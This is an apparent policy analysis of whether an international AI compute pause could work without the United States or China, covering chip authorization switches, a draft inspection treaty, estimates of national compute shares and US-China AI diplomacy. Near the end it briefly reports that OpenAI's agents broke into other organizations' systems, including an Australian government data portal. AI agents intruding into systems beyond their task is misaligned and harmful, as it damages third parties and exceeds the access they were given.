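# Whether a compute pause regime works without the United States or China

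## What a compute pause regime is and what it would mean for it to work

A compute pause regime is an international arrangement that can slow or stop large-scale AI computing for a period. Compute here means the processing capacity of the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI systems. No such regime exists. Proponents mostly fear that AI companies will build a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it, and they want governments to be able to delay its development. Their proposals are all vulnerable because most of the work on the most capable systems happens in the United States and China, and either government could refuse to join, or leave after some years.

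### Why chips are the lever

Under present methods, AI systems improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for controlling chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization. They reason that inspectors can count chips, whereas a researcher can carry an algorithm in her head. Chips are also expensive and specialized, and a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick for AI hardware, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so private individuals rarely own that many. Few firms can make such chips, and most of the world's supply comes from Taiwan, home of TSMC, the leading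 manufacturer.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise against relying on watching for large data centers instead. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several modest buildings may come to replace one giant one, and spies may miss a hidden building. The narrow route from chip factory to customer is easier to follow.

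A limit on chips alone holds AI back less over time, though, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold every year. Single inventions can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

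### Buterin's soft pause

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sketched a way to build a pause into AI chips. The title abbreviates his view that people should speed up technologies that help them defend themselves, without giving central authorities more power. A worldwide switch for AI hardware fits poorly with that view, but he considers one as a concession to critics in AI safety, who had told him that strong AI might be only three years away, too soon for defensive technology to mature. He still prefers liability rules that would let people harmed by an AI system sue those who used, deployed or built it, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment it hijacked. He would turn to hardware only if he became convinced that liability rules were too weak.

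The aim would then be the ability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He considers so short a delay valuable because he thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a century of complacent work.

Under chip authorization, hardware works only as long as it keeps receiving fresh permission. Buterin's scheme would grant that permission through digital signatures. A digital signature is a short string computed from a message with a secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Every industrial-scale AI machine would contain a small trusted chip, while consumer devices would not. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each issue a signature once a week. The machine would stop unless its trusted chip had verified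 all three signatures for that week.

Most importantly, the signatures would be device-independent. Because the signed message would name no particular machine, the same three signatures would unlock every machine on earth, and the signers could not let one run without letting all of them run. Buterin adds that machines could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would keep the signers from passing them privately to a favored user. He wants this all-or-nothing rule because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments that regulate AI by ordinary law tend to exempt their own militaries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China. Buterin calls that risky and would rather limit everyone equally.

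That even-handedness is a drawback when a great power stays outside. The signers could not switch off one country's machines as a penalty, because any string that kept the other members' machines running would keep the defector's running too. A pause would also bind only machines that contain the trusted chip. Machines built before the scheme began would keep working, as would any made in an outsider's own factories. Buterin settles for a target of 90 to 99 percent because he hopes to avoid imposing harsh measures on small countries against their will. The remaining 1 to 10 percent leaves room for small holdouts, but not for a power with a large chip stock of its own.

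He calls both liability and the hardware switch imperfect stopgaps, and guesses that in about five years a laptop will do whatever a supercomputer can do today. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold each year during a pause, they would cancel a 90 percent cut in compute in about two years (3² = 9) and a 99 percent cut in a little over four (3⁴ = 81). Research would probably slow once the chips used for experiments were shut off, so this may take longer. Even so, restricting compute suits a delay of a year or two and would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

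### A pause by treaty and inspection

The MIRI draft of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, relies instead on law and inspectors, and it would leave existing chips running while controlling what their owners do with them. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations (elementary arithmetic steps on the chip). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 operations. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report it beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, measured by on-paper power, into declared sites open to inspection. The threshold is set at 16 because that many H100s, running continuously at full speed, would need about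 a week for 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because a cap on operations alone would erode at the threefold rate.

Buterin's switch would stop all work on the machines for a year or two, while the MIRI draft would forbid only some work and might last for decades. Three international bodies would hold the keys to Buterin's switch, whereas a council would govern MIRI's coalition, starting with only the United States and China, acting by consensus and giving each a veto. For a government that leaves, the most important difference is whether its chips still work. It could quit the MIRI treaty, send the inspectors home and use its chips the same day, but if it left Buterin's scheme during a pause, its machines would not run until its engineers defeated the trusted chip.

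### What exists of the hardware

How long those engineers would need depends on hardware that does not exist yet. Today's tools can report a chip's location, but an authorization system needs chips that stop working without authorization and stay disabled even when the state holding them tries to get them running.

Location verification is the more advanced of the two. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds is at most about 1,500 kilometers away, and replies to several servers narrow the area down. Nvidia built such a check into optional software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as relying on communication delay and the chips' security features. Nvidia now offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio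 per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install a program on their servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest chip generations, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool, but gave no starting date.

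Nvidia's location-verification software cannot halt a chip. While it was still in development, Nvidia told CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star reposted, that neither the company nor outsiders could use it to disable anything: "There is no kill switch." Nvidia also presents the software as a way for customers to track their own equipment, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

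American lawmakers are moving toward requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, but so far away from requiring features that could disable them. The Chip Security Act would mandate the monitoring. In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared it for the annual defense bill, which had yet to pass, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyzes an earlier draft of the act, which left out consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and put off any throttling of performance until after a feasibility study. The official proposal closest to chip authorization came from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from booting up unless they held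 a proper export license. The US government would be the only signer and permission would be tied to the particular chip, whereas Buterin's design has more than one signer and does not tie permission to particular chips.

People disagree about how hard even tracking would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia's own people told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, cites working prototypes on H100 chips. The objection is weak now that Nvidia is imposing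 its own tracker on customers abroad, but the dispute is about smugglers and provides little evidence about governments.

The closest design to a switch that could withstand a government is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which Scher and Thiergart discuss. A secure processor beside the AI chip enforces rules, such as which other chips the AI chip may communicate with, and sits in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and no such product has come to market. Scher and Thiergart also judged that most verification methods needed years of research and that current AI chips might not be secure against a well-funded state. A year later, Scher and colleagues still described remote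 checks as at an early stage, and noted that an owner whose chips nobody can find could decline to update their software. The MIRI draft begins with inspectors who visit and count chips because they need no new technology.

### Three tests and four kinds of absence

A regime might be worth having even if it leaked, so "works" should be a matter of degree. The tests here are how much the regime covers, how much delay it causes and whether it survives.

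Coverage is the amount of compute the regime can stop. If members hold a share *s* of the world's compute and a fraction *e* of it stops when ordered, the worldwide cut is *s* × *e*. Buterin's target of a 90 percent cut requires members to hold at least 90 percent of the total if all of their compute stops, and about 95 percent if a twentieth of it keeps running. A single outsider with more than a tenth of the total therefore makes the target impossible to meet. Shares can mislead because, as Scher and colleagues stress, danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. It also matters whether a tenth of the world's compute is spread across thousands of small firms or held by one government that can use it all on a single project.

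Delay is the time an outsider needs to reach the frontier where the members stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Both figures are rough and based on the gaps between each country's leading developers in 2025. Catching up could take longer because followers could no longer copy new models released by the leader, or less time if they could buy the chips the leader no longer uses. Compared with Buterin's one to two years, a lone American pause is too short and a joint one is just about long enough.

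Survival means that the regime still functions after a great power has refused to join or has left. It functions if the remaining members keep to the limits, pay for the inspectors and still believe that the others do too. A regime can do well on coverage when it starts and fail on survival three years later.

A power can be absent in four ways, each of which makes these tests harder to meet in a different way. The simplest is refusal, where the state never joins. The founders know this from the outset, so they can decide whether the regime waits for that state or starts without it. They do this by setting the entry-into-force threshold, the condition on membership that a treaty must meet before it binds anyone. But they don't know how many chips the state has, because no inspector has ever counted them.

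If the United States or China joined and then left, the other members would know which larger clusters it had owned a few months before, because the MIRI draft requires each member to hand over a register of them and update it at least every 90 days. The members would also have designed the regime on the assumption that the departing state would take part. The draft allows mid-sized training runs only with the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors, so the remaining members would have to rewrite that rule before anyone could lawfully start such a run.

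A state that defaults stays in the regime but stops paying its dues. Its chips remain under the rules, so coverage and delay hold up at first, and the initial harm is the lost funding. Scher and colleagues would fund the regular budget from obligatory dues (assessed contributions), collected only from members of the governing council. At first only two states would pay, so if one defaulted, the inspectors would depend on the other for funding.

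The worst case is a hostile exit, in which a state leaves and then works against the regime, for instance by punishing its officials, pressuring chipmakers, or rewarding other members that also leave. Buterin's rule of three signatures out of three is vulnerable to this because any one signing body can stop all the compliant machines, and all three must sign to end a pause. A state that had removed the trusted chips from its own machines and had leverage over one signer could therefore keep everyone else's machines switched off.

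## How much of the world's AI compute a partial coalition would cover

A regime without the United States would leave out roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. One without China would leave out 5 to 15 percent, depending on what the estimate counts. Buterin's 90 percent target is attainable if China's share is 5 percent, but not if it is 15 percent. Nearly all the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them from company accounts, customs records and satellite images.

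### What the national shares measure

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview of the group's work, includes the newest estimate, from October 2026, of which countries AI chips end up in. It estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. Epoch works mainly from customs records, which show where hardware crossed a border but not who ended up controlling it. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked into Megaspeed, which press reports call the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. The company imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Chips that stay in Megaspeed's Southeast Asian data centers still count as Southeast Asian.

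Counting chips by owner roughly halves China's share. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Epoch starts from the sales of five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

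Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between estimates of 5 and 10 percent for China's share of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's newsletter, *Weekly*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total at around 20 million. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent. The low and high ends of Epoch's smuggling estimate give 7 and 14 percent.

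The highest figure for China's share is also the oldest. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI clusters (groups of chips linked to work together) that Epoch AI knew of, and China had 15 percent. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data and treated the Chinese totals as lower bounds, because outsiders can verify only some of China's systems. China's share could still be below 15 percent, because the database misses clusters in other countries too.

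Epoch AI has since built a better map of large data centers from satellite images and building permits, but on 3 December 2026 it estimated that the map covered only 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites on the map are American. Finding the rest is hard because small sites add up but are easy to overlook, some local governments don't put permits online, and Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

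Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites one of the few estimates that do not depend on Epoch. The figure, released at a Chinese conference, put China's national total in June 2025 at 788 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs just under 10^15 such operations per second, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. This roughly agrees with the ownership figures, in which Chinese companies' holdings rise from 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million two years later, though the two totals may not count the same chips.

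None of these estimates shows who is using the machines. A Chinese developer can rent compute in Malaysia or the United States over the internet, and Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use data centers outside China if they pass checks on sanctions and end use. Renting is common everywhere. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. Epoch estimates how much compute individual developers use, but so far only for five American ones, so there is no comparable public figure for China.

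For a pause, location is the most useful of these measures, because a government can shut down any data center on its territory, regardless of who owns or rents it. A coalition without China would therefore also stop the machines that Chinese companies rent in member countries. If the United States stayed out, companies in member countries could obey the pause at home and rent American machines remotely, unless their governments detected and banned it.

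### The cut with a power missing

The table shows how much world compute would fall under each way of counting if members stopped 99 percent of theirs. That assumption is generous because the best public map covers only about half of the world's compute.

| Coalition | By destination, since 2022 | By owner, end of 2025 | By location of known clusters, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country | 99% | 99% | 99% |
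| Without China | 89% | 94% | 84% |
| Without the United States | 28% | at most 29% | 25% |
| Without either | 18% | at most 24% | 10% |

The owner column gives upper limits because Epoch AI's clearest figure for American ownership covers only five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and other American firms own more.

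Without China, the coalition would be close to Buterin's lower target of 90 percent and well short of his upper target of 99. It would exceed 90 percent only if China's share is below 9 percent, which the evidence can't settle. The difference hardly matters, since Buterin's range is a rough guess at how much would be enough, and a cut of 89 percent would slow research about as much as one of 90. A more serious worry is that nearly all the compute still running would belong to China.

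Without the United States, the cut is less than a third of what Buterin wanted, on any of the three counts. Even 28 percent is optimistic, because it requires China and every other country to join. The 18 percent outside the United States and China is spread across many countries, and American companies own a good part of it. One of the largest planned projects in Epoch's cluster database is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with several American firms. If the US government opposed the pause, host governments would have to switch off American companies' machines against its wishes.

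### The chips already in use

These percentages assume that members can stop every kind of chip they have. Under chip authorization, they could not do so at first, because Buterin's switch would not cover the installed base (the AI chips already made and in use).

The faster the world's compute grows, the sooner chips with the switch would make up most of it. Suppose compute grows 2.5 times a year, nobody retires any chips, and every chip made after the start date contains the switch. Call the stock on the start date 1. After a year the total is 2.5, so the old chips make up 1/2.5, or 40 percent, and the new ones 60 percent. After two years the total is 2.5² = 6.25, and the new chips make up 84 percent. The next table multiplies those shares by the members' share of compute, using the destination figures. It again lets 1 percent slip through and assumes that members' and outsiders' compute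 grows at the same pace.

| Years after the start | Share of world compute made since the start | Cut if every country joins | Cut without China | Cut without the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59% | 53% | 17% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% | 75% | 23% |
| 3 | 94% | 93% | 83% | 26% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 88% | 27% |

Even if every country joined, the hardware alone could not deliver a 90 percent cut until about two years and seven months after factories started shipping chips with the switch. That is a long wait for people who fear powerful AI within a few years. Because the stock of chips is growing quickly, any delay in starting would also leave many more chips outside the scheme. At growth of 2.5 times a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become 125 million by the end of 2027, and if the scheme started then, none of them would have the switch.

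The growth rate is well supported for the recent past. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. The total stock of computing power has been growing a little faster, and tripled in 2025. If yearly sales kept growing 2.5-fold from there, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, before settling toward 2.5. A November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, is consistent with these rates. Using these slightly faster rates barely changes the new chips' share, which becomes 63 percent after one year and 85 percent after two.

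Chip retirement also makes little difference. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. If every chip stopped working at exactly four years, the new chips' share after two years would be 86 percent instead of 84 percent, because few of the chips in use on the start date would have reached that age by then.

A slowdown would matter more. If compute doubled each year, the new chips' share would reach only 50 percent after one year and 75 percent after two. Epoch sees hints of slower growth since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. Money may also run short. In June 2026, the big cloud companies' spending on equipment was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The scheme itself could also slow growth, because buyers who saw it coming would have a reason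 to stock up on chips without the switch beforehand and perhaps to buy fewer afterward. Both would keep the old chips' share high for longer.

Members could get around much of this by legally requiring owners to shut down the old machines and sending inspectors to check, or by retrofitting the machines with something like FlexHEG. Either approach would make the pause depend on each government policing its own companies and military, which Buterin wanted to avoid.

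Growth also quickly undoes a small cut. If the United States stayed outside the coalition and everyone else switched off 28 percent of the world's AI compute, the world total would recover in about four months, assuming US compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the members kept selling the United States chips.

### Why a tenth in one place counts for more

The world's AI compute is spread across many users. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had been using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because chips take months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. Epoch also estimated that the five American developers with the most compute together used less than half of the working total. The rest was used for other work, such as choosing advertisements and social media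 posts or running smaller companies' models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab at about 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI at 0.6 million.

A tenth of all the compute sold by then is 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the best-equipped AI company in the world had. An outsider that gathered that much into one project might have had a larger advantage in research, because OpenAI used only about half its compute in 2025 to develop models and the other half to run them for customers. A government in a hurry could choose not to serve customers. At their on-paper speed, 2 million H100s would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run in eight minutes.

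Pooling a country's compute is harder than the totals suggest. China's compute is divided among many companies, which would resist losing it, and the chips come from different makers and sit in different buildings. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one. H100-equivalents also overstate how useful some chips are for large training runs, because Epoch calculates them from peak operations per second and ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which such runs depend on heavily. The distance between buildings may become less of an obstacle as developers learn to spread runs over several sites, but a state would probably still need many months to turn a tenth of the world's compute into one working project.

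Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, to around 7 million H100-equivalents, while a tenth of the world's total would reach only 5 or 6 million. It reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute had been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If this continues, a tenth of the world's compute will be a shrinking fraction of what a leading developer has. That weakens the case for treating an outsider with that share as a rival to the leading developers, at least until a pause stops their growth but not the outsider's.

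The concentration of AI compute makes enforcement easier for a coalition that includes the United States. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so the US government could halt most of it by giving orders to those companies. A single data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, now holds about 1.48 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, more than all Chinese companies legally owned a year ago.

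Epoch AI (2026) believes the five developers with the most compute are all American. A pause by every country except the United States would cut world compute by 28 percent and might close some data centers that those five rent abroad, but all five could keep training new models at home.

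## What the United States and China have signed and refused on AI

The United States and China are the two countries a pause most needs, and neither has ever accepted a binding international limit on its own AI development. Both have signed nonbinding declarations, and each has refused to sign others.

### Summits and United Nations votes

| Date | Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
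| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable AI | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement on severe AI risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
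| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the panel's 40 members | Against | For |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to study the danger together. They set no limits and appointed no inspectors. The signatories of the Seoul statement came closer to a limit by agreeing to define thresholds beyond which a system's risks would be too severe without safeguards. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the statement.

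At the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, but because its officials thought the declaration did too little to address global governance and national security.

American opposition at the United Nations has gone further. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel can publish assessments but has no power over governments or companies, so the United States was objecting to even an advisory UN role in AI. At the New Delhi summit later that month, Kratsios again rejected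 global governance, but the United States endorsed the voluntary declaration.

### What China offers and what it asks for

Chinese officials speak more favorably of international rules. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must keep the ability to press a stop button at critical moments. No senior Chinese official has come closer to endorsing the capability that pause advocates want, though Zhang did not say who should control it. Xi Jinping has since been vaguer. When he met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government could do both without slowing AI development.

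Much of China's AI diplomacy is about spreading the technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a Shanghai-based world AI cooperation organization, and Xi has since offered to help developing countries build their own AI. In July 2026 Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At the Shanghai conference that month China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Partners will not necessarily join the new organization, so the number is only a rough guide to its potential membership. Most of these countries probably own few AI chips and would add little to a pause. They would also be joining to get access to AI, which a pause would delay.

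The Chinese government has also used talks about AI safety to complain about American chip controls, as it did at the first official dialogue with the Biden administration in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a summary of Chinese state radio in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. The next round came 28 months later. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

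The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both sets of talks. Combining the talks makes it easier to exchange a safety commitment for access to chips, but a breakdown over trade could also disrupt the safety talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

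So far the talks have withstood such friction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Yet three days later Xi pledged closer cooperation on AI. China has broken off security talks over matters less closely related to their subject. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control consultations with the United States, begun eight months earlier, because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

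### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, and in Washington in September they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which differ in two places. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

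Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the American title does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over the superhuman systems that pause advocates fear. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither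 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In February 2026 both had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 countries endorsed at a conference in Spain. The clearest precedent is Xi and Biden's narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The incident channel is a more practical step, though its terms are still open. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments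 would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

Some on the Chinese side appear to want firmer obligations. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It called for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen when a government fails to report one. Such a rule would be the first American-Chinese commitment on AI with a penalty for breaking it. It would give officials practice in handling sensitive information from the other side, but it would not show either government how many chips the other has.

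Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next round to cover how to test advanced models before their release. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, described it as upcoming. Both accounts predate the 27th, so they show that the governments scheduled the meeting but not whether it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a summit conversation is a poor substitute for a working session between officials.

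### Voluntary rules at home, and Trump's objections to more

Trump's main domestic step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). Auditors might one day produce records that an international inspector could use. But the companies accepted no cap on computing, and an agreement between a president and his own country's firms gives China no assurance that the firms will comply.

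On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The same day, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details. NPR's report, carried in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. Two months earlier, when he agreed to the incident channel, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

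These statements may be consistent if Trump objects more to international bodies than to rules, and will consider limits that he negotiates with Xi in person. That would fit the American vote against a powerless UN panel. It fits the second half of his sentence in Shenzhen less well, since a pause would "control or stifle" AI. He might also have been speaking loosely on one or both days.

At the same press conference Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the United States. If he follows through, he will shrink the already small share of compute that a coalition without the United States could reach.

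### How far the record predicts behavior on a pause

The signatures are weak evidence, because none of them required the signatory to give anything up. The refusals are stronger evidence about the United States. A government that votes against a panel of scientists is unlikely to give international bodies the power to switch off its data centers, so Buterin's scheme looks out of reach under this administration. The MIRI treaty, with its two founding members, is closer to the way Trump likes to negotiate. But it would put Chinese inspectors inside American data centers, and no American official has suggested accepting anything like that.

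China's intentions are harder to infer. It can support UN governance at little risk to itself while the United States blocks strong UN rules, so nobody has seen what the Chinese government would do if asked to shut down its own largest data centers. Its absence from the Seoul statement on severe risks is a minor reason to doubt it would agree. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in the VOA report on the incident channel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. A pause would require China to stop while still behind.

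McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both forecasts are reasonable given the record, but they assume that the conditions behind it will persist. The incident channel followed months in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, including an Australian government data portal, and a worse accident could lead both governments to agree to more.

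American policy has also changed quickly without an accident. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months later. The United States proposed the UN's first AI resolution, then less than two years later opposed the appointment of the UN's scientific panel. Future changes could favor a pause. The Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. But she is one representative, and Trump has two years left in office.

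That timetable is awkward for chip authorization, because the new hardware would take years to spread. If factories began shipping chips with the switch in January 2027, a 90 percent cut would not be possible until August 2029, seven months after Trump's successor takes office. If Trump agreed to the scheme now, he would be relying on his successor to carry it out.

An earlier test will come from Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt a pact on AI standards in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says he will need both US and Chinese approval. One person familiar with the plan described it as almost a coalition of the willing. Burnham is likely to start with private talks and make no substantial move at the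 handover in Miami, because the US administration opposes international regulation.

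## A regime without China: what its own chip industry can supply

If China refused to join a pause, the other countries could stop selling it AI chips and renting it computing time. Chinese developers would then have only the chips already in the country and whatever Chinese factories could add. Those factories make a small share of the world's new compute, and most forecasters expect that to continue until at least 2030. But because the world total is very large, even a small share can be enough to train a powerful system.

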